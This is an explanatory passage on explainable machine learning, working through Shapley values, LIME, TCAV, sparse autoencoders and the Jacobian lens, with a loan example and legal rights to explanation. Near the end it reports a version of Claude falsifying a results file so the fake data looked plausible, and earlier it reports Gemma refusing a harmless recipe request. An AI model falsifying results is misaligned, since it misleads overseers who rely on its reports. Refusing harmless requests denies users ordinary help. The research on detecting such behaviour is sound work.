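| Nothing | 3/8 |
| High income | 3/4 |
| Blemished record | 1/4 |
| Short job | 1/4 |
| High income, blemished record | 1/2 |
| High income, short job | 1/2 |
| Blemished record, short job | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

The first bracket in the formula gives each change its weight. It is the share of all possible orders in which someone learns exactly the facts in S before learning feature i. Three facts have six possible orders. For income, the changes are:

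- Income first (two orders): the average rises from 3/8 to 3/4, a change of +3/8.
- Income after one other fact (two orders): it rises from 1/4 to 1/2, a change of +1/4.
- Income last (two orders): it stays at 0.

The average of the six changes is (2 × 3/8 + 2 × 1/4 + 0) / 6 = +5/24.

For the payment record, they are:

- Record first (two orders): the average falls from 3/8 to 1/4, a change of −1/8.
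- Record after income (one order): it falls from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of −1/4.
- Record after job (one order): it falls from 1/4 to 0, a change of −1/4.
- Record last (two orders): it falls from 1/2 to 0, a change of −1/2.

This gives (−1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 1) / 6 = −7/24. The rule treats job length and the record the same way, so the value for job length is also −7/24. The three values add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is this applicant's decision (0) minus the average decision (3/8).

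Shapley values measure how far each fact about the applicant moved the average decision, and in which direction. They do not show how the features work together, so a reader could not tell from +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24 that changing either the record or the job would have been enough.

Shapley values also give a number to income, which appears in no sufficient reason and no counterfactual. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents this as a defect and finds cases where a relevant feature gets a value of zero. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the feature with the largest Shapley value, ignoring sign, plays no role in the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with any number of yes-or-no features, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

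The proofs are sound if "relevant" means "part of a sufficient reason". But +5/24 is still correct in another sense, because the high income did count in the applicant's favour. It misleads when someone reads it as a reason for the refusal, and people who look only at which features have the largest values are likely to do so. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of which functions have the problem to later research, and Ignatiev and colleagues had found a strong correlation between SHAP's output and contrastive explanations in their experiments.

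Shapley values also depend on what it means for a feature to be unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe several definitions of v. The calculation above averages over the whole population, but an analyst can instead compare the applicant with one reference person and give each unknown feature that person's value. The results for the refused applicant are very different:

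| Compared with | Income | Record | Job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all eight kinds | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 | −3/8 |
| Someone with high income, clean record, long job | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Someone with low income, blemished record, short job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, no feature gets any blame, because the lender would refuse both people. If the analyst codes the less favourable values as zeros, this reference is the all-zeros input, which Sarpong and Commey list as a common choice in gradient-based methods. The arithmetic in every row is correct, but an applicant who received only one row would not know how much the blame depended on the comparison.

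Even an average over the population can be computed in two ways. The analyst can vary the unknown features independently of the known ones, or average only over people who resemble the applicant on the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, as they are in the loan example. If the lender's records also included age group, and older applicants always had long jobs and younger ones short jobs, the results would differ. The first method would give age a value of zero, because the model ignores it. The second would give age the same negative value as job length, because anyone known to be young would also be known to have a short job. A regulator checking whether the model uses age needs the first method, but might learn more from the second about how the model treats young people.

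### A simple model that fits nearby

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains an output by fitting a simple model around it. The program makes many altered copies of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits the simple model to the results. The explanation is

*the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).*

G is a family of simple models, usually linear ones that multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. L measures how badly the simple model g matches the original model f on the altered copies, and πₓ gives more weight to copies close to x. Ω measures the complexity of g, for example by counting the features it uses. LIME therefore favours a good fit but penalises complexity.

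This is much like the sum that Rudin's algorithms minimise when they search for a readable rule. Those algorithms fit the rule to what happened to past borrowers, and people use it in place of a black box. LIME instead fits its simple model to the black box's outputs near one input, and the black box still makes the decisions.

LIME has a looser connection to the older accounts than sufficient reasons or counterfactuals do. Darwiche and Hirth suggest treating its output as an approximation of a sufficient reason. Researchers who tested LIME this way called an approximation optimistic if it left out part of a sufficient reason and pessimistic if it included too much. For the refused loan, "blemished record" alone would be optimistic, and all three facts together would be pessimistic. Sarpong and Commey note that LIME is also mathematically related to Shapley values, because with certain weights,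 a regression of this kind produces them exactly.

LIME finds the simple model that behaves most like the original near a given input. The result depends on how the program alters the input and what it counts as "near". A linear model gives a clean record one fixed weight, whereas under the loan rule a clean record changes the decision only for people with a high income and a short time in their job. The weights alone do not show where the linear model stops matching the original.

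### A claim and evidence for every part

None of these four definitions refers to a person, although the 2017 phrase requires terms that a human can understand. In Rosenfeld and Richardson's summary, the philosopher Peter Achinstein instead regarded explaining as communication in which one person gives another the knowledge they asked for. On this view, an explanation can be incomplete if the person asking doesn't need a complete one.

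Merry and colleagues combine this idea with a formal requirement. An explanation must suit a stated audience, language and purpose, and consist of claims that the audience can check. Their December 2025 test is whether someone can explain the *whole* model in this way.

1. Draw the model as a network of operations, with arrows that show how data flows between them.
2. Divide the network into parts. For each part, write a claim about what it does and attach evidence for the claim.
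3. Wherever parts join, write a claim about how they combine, and attach evidence for that too.
4. Continue until one claim covers the whole model, from its inputs to its output.

Merry and colleagues define an annotation as a part of a model together with a claim about that part and evidence for the claim. The evidence may be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part to see what changes. They call a model inherently explainable if someone can produce valid annotations for every part and every combination of parts.

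The loan rule passes easily. One annotation could be that a clean record or a long job satisfies the second requirement, and another that the model approves an applicant only if their income is also high. Running the model on all eight kinds of applicant would prove both.

The requirement to explain combinations is the most useful part of the test. In a regression with 10,000 features, a claim about each feature's weight is easy to write and verify. But the only claim about how the features combine may be that the model adds them all up, which is true and tells the audience almost nothing. Merry and colleagues conclude that such a model is probably not explainable in any useful sense unless its features fall into meaningful groups. Their formal conditions do not quite establish this, because they concede that the claim about addition is formally valid. It fails only because an audience would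 not find it helpful, so this key part of the test still relies on human judgement.

Merry and colleagues' argument about neural networks is weaker. A small network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections if each layer is fully connected to the next. This gives 2³³⁶ possible subsets of connections, about 10¹⁰¹, and they infer that finding the meaningful ones is intractable. Nobody can check every subset, but a researcher might find a meaningful part in some other way. The test is also a sufficient condition for explainability, not a necessary one, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

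Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a model that estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next five years. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. Researchers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients, with separate versions for women and men. It has 12 predictors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and three terms for interactions between them. The risk is

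*1 − S₀^exp(η),*

where η is the sum of the contributions from the predictors and S₀ is the chance that a person with η = 0 has no cardiovascular event within five years. For women S₀ is 0.9832. A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol who is in the baseline group on everything else therefore has a risk of about 1.7%.

The claim in the annotation for age is that each additional year raises the risk by about 7–8% in relative terms. The evidence is the weight on age, which is 0.0756 for women. Since exp(0.0756) is 1.078, this weight corresponds to an increase of about 7.8% per year. For a woman ten years older than average but otherwise the same, η is 0.756 and the formula gives a risk of about 3.5%. Merry and colleagues write one such annotation for each of the 12 predictors. They write four more on how the predictors combine within groups, such as demographic factors and treatments,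 and one on how the groups combine into the final risk.

The annotation for blood pressure medicine shows why a claim can be more useful than a number. The model assigns a 34–40% higher risk to people who take the medicine. A reader who saw only the weight might conclude that the medicine is dangerous, but the annotation explains that doctors prescribe it to people who are already at higher risk. The pneumonia model could mislead readers in the same way, but in the opposite direction. However, the weight is evidence only for the higher risk in the model. The evidence in the annotation does not prove the explanation about doctors, which is a claim about the world.

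The published explanation of PREDICT also contains mistakes. In one annotation, Merry and colleagues write that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the evidence they give there is an increase of 9% for women and 8% for men. In another, they write that all the weights in its group are statistically significant, but in the annotation for family history they write that this factor is not significant in women. They drafted the text with a generative AI tool and then checked it by hand, and the sentence on how long the final check took still has a placeholder for the number of hours.

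The published explanation fails the test, which requires every annotation to be valid. PREDICT may still be explainable, since the errors are easy to correct. They are also easy to find because each claim appears next to its evidence, whereas a fluent paragraph about smoking would have been harder to check.

Merry and colleagues do not count feature attributions as explanations. An attribution is a number, not a claim about how the model behaves, so they treat it as possible evidence for such a claim. For the loan, "+5/24 for income" would not count as an explanation, but "a high income never causes a refusal" would, and running the model could verify it. This is a little too strict, because an exact statement of what a Shapley value measures is also a claim that others can check. But few people who receive a chart of attributions also receive that statement.

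The test does not measure whether an explanation suits its purpose, and Merry and colleagues leave model creators to establish that separately. They admit that writing and checking annotations takes a lot of time, and that no tools exist yet to help. They do not recommend reporting that someone has explained, say, 90% of a model, because nobody may know in advance whether the remaining 10% is the part that matters.

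### How often methods disagree

Most people choose a method without first choosing a definition, then run one or more programs and look at the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

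The data scientists did not mind if the numbers differed, because they knew that LIME and SHAP measure different things. To them, two methods disagreed when they picked different features as the most important, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, where the analyst chooses k. Rank agreement also requires each feature to have the same position in both lists.

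They then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. For one comparison, they trained a neural network to reproduce the risk scores of COMPAS, the tool that American courts use. The network had only seven features, so they could calculate exact Shapley values instead of estimating them. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

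Feature agreement looked better on this network, but Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of only seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, so even two unrelated methods would score at least 0.6.

Disagreement was worse for text. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, which is no better than chance.

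Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Some chose a method for its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is worrying because people who accept only the explanations they expected will not find out that a model has learned something unexpected. Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Half of them had a personal rule for choosing, about a third had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation matched the model better. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 people.

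Later work has looked for the causes. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to features that depend on each other or interact, and searches for groups of inputs on which the methods agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines disagreement within a single method when its settings change, as happened with the three reference points for the loan. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. If so, better engineering will remove some disagreements but not all.

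The same method can even give different explanations for models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds this when it applies SHAP to different types of model. The points model from the previous section, which gives two points for a high income and one for each of the other features, shows how this can happen. It makes the same eight decisions as the lender's rule, so the Shapley values for its decisions are also the same. But analysts often explain a model's score instead of its decision. The refused applicant has two points, which is also the average, and the Shapley values for the score are +1 for income and −1/2 each for the record and the job. Income now has the largest value, although the model would still have refused the applicant without the high income.

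*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This might help if the training produces a simpler model, since Krishna and colleagues found some signs that disagreement grows with model complexity. But methods that agree can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* points out. For example, two methods that both compared the refused applicant with someone who had a low income, a blemished record and little time in their job would agree that none of the three features mattered.

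## What makes terms understandable

The formal definitions of an explanation all started with named features. An applicant can act on a counterfactual that mentions a clean payment record because they understand the words. But a network that sorts photographs receives only pixel brightness, and a language model converts all text into lists of numbers. If the smallest change that alters the network's output involves 40 pixels, it could satisfy the definition of a counterfactual and still be meaningless to a person. Unlike Full Spectrum Command, a learned model needs somebody to supply the terms after it has been trained.

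### Words and patches of the input

LIME takes its terms from the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described each input in two ways, as the numbers the model reads and as a list of yes-or-no facts for the person. For a text, each fact is whether a certain word is present. For a photograph, it is whether a certain patch of similar neighbouring pixels is visible. LIME makes its altered copies by removing words or blanking out patches at random, then fits a simple model using only the yes-or-no facts. The user gets a short list of words with weights, or the photograph with only the most important patches showing.

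The method can fail when the model responds to something missing from the list of facts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so an explanation made of patches cannot express it.

A highlighted patch also shows where the model responded, but not what it responded to. In another example from the paper, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A person who sees the highlighted patch has to supply the word "snow", and someone else might think "white" or "outdoors". Each word would lead people to expect different mistakes. A model that relies on white would mistake a husky on a white carpet for a wolf, but one that relies on snow might not.

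### A concept that the user brings

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept the user already has, even if no input corresponds to it. Been Kim, who had co-written the 2017 definition of interpretability, published the method with colleagues in 2018. In their best-known example, they measured how much stripes matter when a network recognises zebras.

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a network that reads applicants' bank statements. No input is labelled "seasonal worker", but a regulator suspects that the network treats seasonal workers badly. The regulator runs statements from seasonal workers and a random set of other statements through the network, recording the activity of one layer. A simple classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the seasonal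 workers.

The next step is to measure whether a small move in that direction would raise the network's score for refusal. For an applicant x, this is the directional derivative

*S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,*

where a(x) is the layer's activity for that applicant, h calculates the refusal score from that activity, and ∇h is the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises with each number in the layer. The TCAV score is the share of refused applicants for whom S(x) is above zero.

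With a layer of only two numbers, an invented concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) and four refused applicants, the calculation looks like this:

| Applicant | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| D | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score depends only on the values' signs, so it would stay the same if applicant A's value were 0.001.

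A classifier can find some boundary between almost any two sets of examples, including meaningless ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many different random sets and discard a concept if its score does not differ reliably from chance. This protects against noise but not against badly chosen examples. If most of the seasonal workers' statements came from one coastal town, the vector might represent the town, but the user would still read the result as a finding about seasonal work because they gave it that label.

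A large advantage of explaining a model in an expert's own terms is that the expert can disagree with the explanation. When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded a disease of the retina, they found that the network gave weight to a sign that doctors associate with a more severe grade than the one it was predicting. A doctor could recognise that as a mistake. But TCAV only tests concepts that someone thinks to test, so it would have missed a pattern for which the doctor had no word.

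### Internal features and their labels

Another approach looks for units inside the network first and names them later. Single neurons are poor candidates, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that searches for better units. It takes the list of numbers x that one layer produces, converts it into a much longer list f that consists mostly of zeros, and rebuilds x from f. Training minimises

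*‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f),*

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and the entries of f are never negative. The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises activity in f, much as the λ in Rudin's algorithms penalises each condition in a rule. Each entry of f is an internal feature. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some of them responded to DNA sequences, others to Hebrew or to legal language.

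The autoencoder gives these features numbers rather than names, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually leave the labelling to a language model, following a procedure that OpenAI published in 2023 for neurons:

1. A language model reads passages in which the unit is strongly active and writes a short description of what they share.
2. A model that has only this description predicts how active the unit will be at each word of some other passages.
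3. The label's score depends on how closely the predictions correlate with the real activity. A perfect match scores 1.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Slightly more than 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher. Labels for sparse autoencoder features tend to score higher, which is one reason researchers adopted sparse autoencoders.

A test that takes less compute has the judging model predict only whether the unit is active somewhere in each passage. The result then depends heavily on the choice of passages. For example, a model might label a feature "money" when it responds to loans. Given five passages about loans and five about gardening, the judge marks only the loan passages as active and gets all ten right. If the gardening passages are replaced with ones about wages and prices, it marks all ten as active and gets only five right,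 even though the label and the feature are the same. An accuracy figure for labels therefore means little without a description of the passages.

Independent tests have raised doubts about the labels. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the OpenAI labels that had the highest scores and found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons affected the output in the ways their labels implied. In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported training sparse autoencoders on untrained language models with random parameters. The labels for the resulting features had scores similar to those for trained models.

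A random network still passes on some information about the words it receives, so one of its features can respond reliably to, say, Hebrew text. The label "Hebrew" would correctly describe when the feature is active. But a person who reads that label in an explanation will probably assume that the network learned to recognise the language and uses it for something, and the score supports neither assumption. Changing a feature and watching the output is a better test of whether the network uses it. Moshkovitz and colleagues point to research from 2024 and 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on this kind of test too, and were worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour.

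### How much a person can take in

Familiar words do not guarantee a readable explanation if there are too many of them or they fit together awkwardly. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. A chunk may be a raw feature, a group of diseases that a doctor knows as "neurological disorder", or a whole example case. They list five properties that might affect how well people understand an explanation:

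- the form of the chunks, such as raw features or example cases
- their number, which may interact with form because one example case holds far more information than one feature
- whether the explanation builds larger chunks out of smaller ones
- how the chunks combine, for instance whether more of something always pushes the output the same way
- whether the explanation includes probabilities

These were hypotheses for others to test. Another was that the right size varies with the reader. A clinician already groups autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, and so can treat them as one chunk instead of two. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms things they know to a smaller one that looks opaque.

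Doshi-Velez and Kim then worked on the experiments themselves. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the size of an explanation, the number of newly defined chunks and the number of repeated terms. The loan rule can illustrate the last two, because someone could write it in any of these ways:

- *Plain:* approve if income is high AND (record is clean OR job is long).
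- *With a new chunk:* "steady" means that the record is clean OR the job is long. Approve if income is high AND the applicant is steady.
- *With a repeated term:* approve if (income is high AND record is clean) OR (income is high AND job is long).

All three give the same decision for every applicant, so any difference in how quickly people use them comes from the wording. Participants in the experiments read rules about the food and medicine of fictional aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. In the loan example, their three tasks would be to work out the decision for an applicant, check whether a suggested decision is right, and judge whether it would still be right if the applicant's job were long instead of short.

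The effects of complexity were consistent across the tasks and both subjects. More complex explanations generally took people longer, and newly defined chunks affected them more than repeated terms did. This is a little surprising, since programmers and lawyers define terms precisely to make long texts easier to read. But the participants met each definition only once and had to learn it on the spot, whereas a loan officer who had used "steady" for years would already know what it meant. The experiments therefore measure the difficulty of learning a new term better than its eventual benefit.

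### New words for what a machine has learned

Some researchers think people will have to learn new terms anyway. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines sort the world into different concepts. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks sentiment_M, with an M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. When people use the ordinary word, they are more likely to stop looking once they have found something familiar.

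They also argue that useful terms have an intermediate level of detail. A complete account of a network's calculations is too detailed to help, and a statement such as "AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position" is too vague for people to predict much from it. (AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself.) Words that stay in use tend to fall between these extremes, because people stop using those that are too narrow to apply often or too broad to be informative.

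The most obvious objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that without the word "house", nobody could talk easily about houses or form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in their title, because a concept that takes a paragraph to describe can be inconvenient to discuss without being impossible to understand.

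Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. The reply is that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen it, since people cannot yet do what such systems do.

To show how a new word might work, they taught a few to Gemma, one of Google's language models:

1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers.
2. Write prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response.
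3. Adjust only the numbers for that word until the model favours the preferred responses.

The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't in the prompt. One new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, and its chance of hitting a randomly chosen number was about 20% after 100 guesses. Picking each number with equal probability would give 69% after 10 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied much more, and it needed far fewer of them to hit the number.

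The researchers conveyed variety, a human idea, to the machine. Their experiment in the other direction, from machine to human, matters more for explanation. Gemma scored its own responses out of five, and the researchers trained a word, good_M, on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When asked for "extremely good_M" responses, Gemma produced ones that averaged 3.8 on its own scale, against 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". When asked for an extremely not good_M tiramisu recipe, the model refused and warned about hazardous ingredients.

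The refusal is informative because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. Once someone notices this pattern, they can describe it in plain English, so in this case at least, the new word helped to find the pattern but was not needed afterward. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that new words do not settle whether an explanation is true of the model. They judge a word by whether people can use it to get what they want.

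### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a better test of whether machines have concepts that people lack, because centuries of books and recorded games show what people know. The evidence is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may still store these concepts in a form that the test misses.

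In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the researchers looked directly for what human players had missed. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. For each concept, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that

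*v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻*

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the better and the worse line. They kept a vector only if examples of it helped another program learn to play such positions, and if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one chess position, most strong players would use a rook to keep attacking a weakened king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

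They therefore taught the concepts without names. Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the share of puzzles each player solved as AlphaZero would:

| Player | Before | After |
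|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. If these were split equally among the three stages, each percentage is based on 12 to 16 puzzles, and the fourth player's gain is just one puzzle. Some of the improvement could also come from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Comparing these players with equally strong ones who had studied unrelated positions would help show how much.

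If the result holds up, people can learn a machine's concept from examples alone, without any "understandable terms" in the sense of the 2017 definition. But the learners were some of the best players in the world, and even they could not easily tell anyone else what they had learned. A lender could hardly expect a refused applicant to find the pattern in 40 sample cases.

### The part of a language model that maps onto words

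Language models already have a large vocabulary of ordinary words, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to read Claude's internal activity. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activity would alter the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. Leaving out a scaling step, the score for each word is then

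*scores = W × J × h,*

where h is the activity at one point in the text and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are those that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix, and they call the part of the activity that a few of these words can describe the J-space.

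The words the lens shows often appear nowhere in the text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the calculation. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. This is stronger evidence than a label's score, because it shows that later steps use what the word stands for. The chain from spider to eight legs is also much closer than a list of weights to the reasoning that van Lent and colleagues wanted to show their players.

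The J-space is only a small part of the model's activity, though. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activity behind a concept such as soccer and split it into the part that up to 16 words could describe and the rest. The describable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They then told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. The substitute was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials when they used the words' own patterns for the swap, in 59% when they used the describable part of the concept, and in only 5% when they used the rest.

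A small part of the activity accounts for nearly everything the model can report about a concept, but the model still uses the rest for much of what it does. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued writing fluent Spanish. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space, the model could still speak fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. An explanation made from these words might therefore show clearly how the model solved a puzzle but reveal little about how it wrote a grammatical sentence.

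This partly supports both sides of the dispute about vocabulary. Existing words can explain more than Hewitt and colleagues' title suggests, since changing them changes the model's reasoning. But the lens can only return words that the model already has, so it could not have discovered a concept without a name, and it cannot capture most of the model's activity. In its basic form, it also covers only single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes one at a time.

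A single word can need interpreting, too. While a version of Claude was falsifying a results file, the lens showed "realistic". Anthropic thinks this probably means the model wanted the false data to look plausible. That may be right, but the model could also have been assessing whether the task was realistic. Anthropic makes the model it studied, although *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

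### What counts as a concept

All these methods are meant to explain models in terms of concepts. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that such research, which makes up 31% of the papers they counted, seldom defines "concept". The complaint is fair, although the methods do imply definitions. In TCAV, a concept is whatever separates one set of examples from another. In a sparse autoencoder, it is a direction that helps rebuild the network's activity but is mostly inactive. In the Jacobian lens, it is a word that the activity makes more likely.

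Schut and colleagues define a concept more explicitly, as "a unit of knowledge", and require that teaching it helps someone else do a task. Of these definitions, theirs makes it clearest when a concept fails, because a student who learns nothing from the examples is evidence against it. It also doesn't require a concept to have a human name, so one can qualify even if nobody can say what it is.

The definitions can lead to different answers about the same model. If the lender's network were a language model, the regulator could probably find a TCAV vector for "seasonal worker" by collecting enough examples. A sparse autoencoder might split the same idea into separate features for summer jobs, irregular pay and farm work. The basic Jacobian lens could not return the phrase, because the phrase is longer than one token.

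## Who the human is, and how understanding is tested

The 2017 definition requires terms that are understandable "to a human", but doesn't specify which human. A grandmaster can learn from a chess position that means nothing to a beginner, and an engineer can likewise understand an explanation that a loan applicant can't. What people need also depends on what they are trying to do. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* therefore calls a system intelligible if the people who deal with it can understand and monitor it well enough to achieve their goals.

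### One refusal and three recipients

The developer who maintains the lender's model wants to find its faults. They need the whole rule, and probably the loan records behind it, because a fault may affect people who haven't applied yet. A counterfactual is poorly suited to this because it shows the developer that a clean payment record would have changed one decision, but not that the model refuses everyone with a low income.

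The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model in this case. A doctor who receives a prediction about a patient is in the same position, and both may have information that the model doesn't. If the loan officer knows that the blemish on the payment record was a bank's mistake, the most useful thing to learn is that the refusal depended on that blemish. The explanation may also have to be short. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours or days.

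The applicant wants to know whether the lender had the right facts, whether there are grounds to challenge the refusal, and what would lead to approval next time. Because the loan rule is short, the lender could answer all three questions by printing the rule next to the applicant's data.

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many people need an interpretation rather than an explanation. An explanation describes the mechanism behind an output, while an interpretation conveys what the output means for a decision, with no more detail than the decision requires. In one of his examples, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation may be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, but the driver needs to know that a mechanic should look at the car. An interpretation works for a driver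 who trusts the light, but less well for the refused applicant, because "the lender considers you a high risk" gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

### What the law entitles an applicant to know

Regulation B, a federal rule that Broniatowski quotes, requires American lenders who refuse credit to disclose the principal reasons and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For the refused applicant, these would be the blemished record and the short time in the job. That wording doesn't require the lender to add that a change to either one would have been enough for approval.

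In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This explanation was easy to follow but apparently did not match the decision, since according to the Vienna court that handled the dispute, it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

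The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give CK her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court how much the GDPR required.

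In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". They can demand a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

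The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, one that told CK to what extent different personal data "would have led to a different result". This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't call it that, and it is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017 with the same law in mind. But the Court said only that a judge could find this sufficient, so a lender can't assume that one counterfactual will always meet its duty.

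The words "actually applied" add the accuracy requirement that the 2017 phrase left out. A lender would fall short if its letter were clear but misdescribed the decision, or if it were accurate but the applicant couldn't follow it. A complete reasoning trace with hundreds of steps would presumably fail because it is too hard to follow. The loan rule is a formula, but not a complex one, so it might pass.

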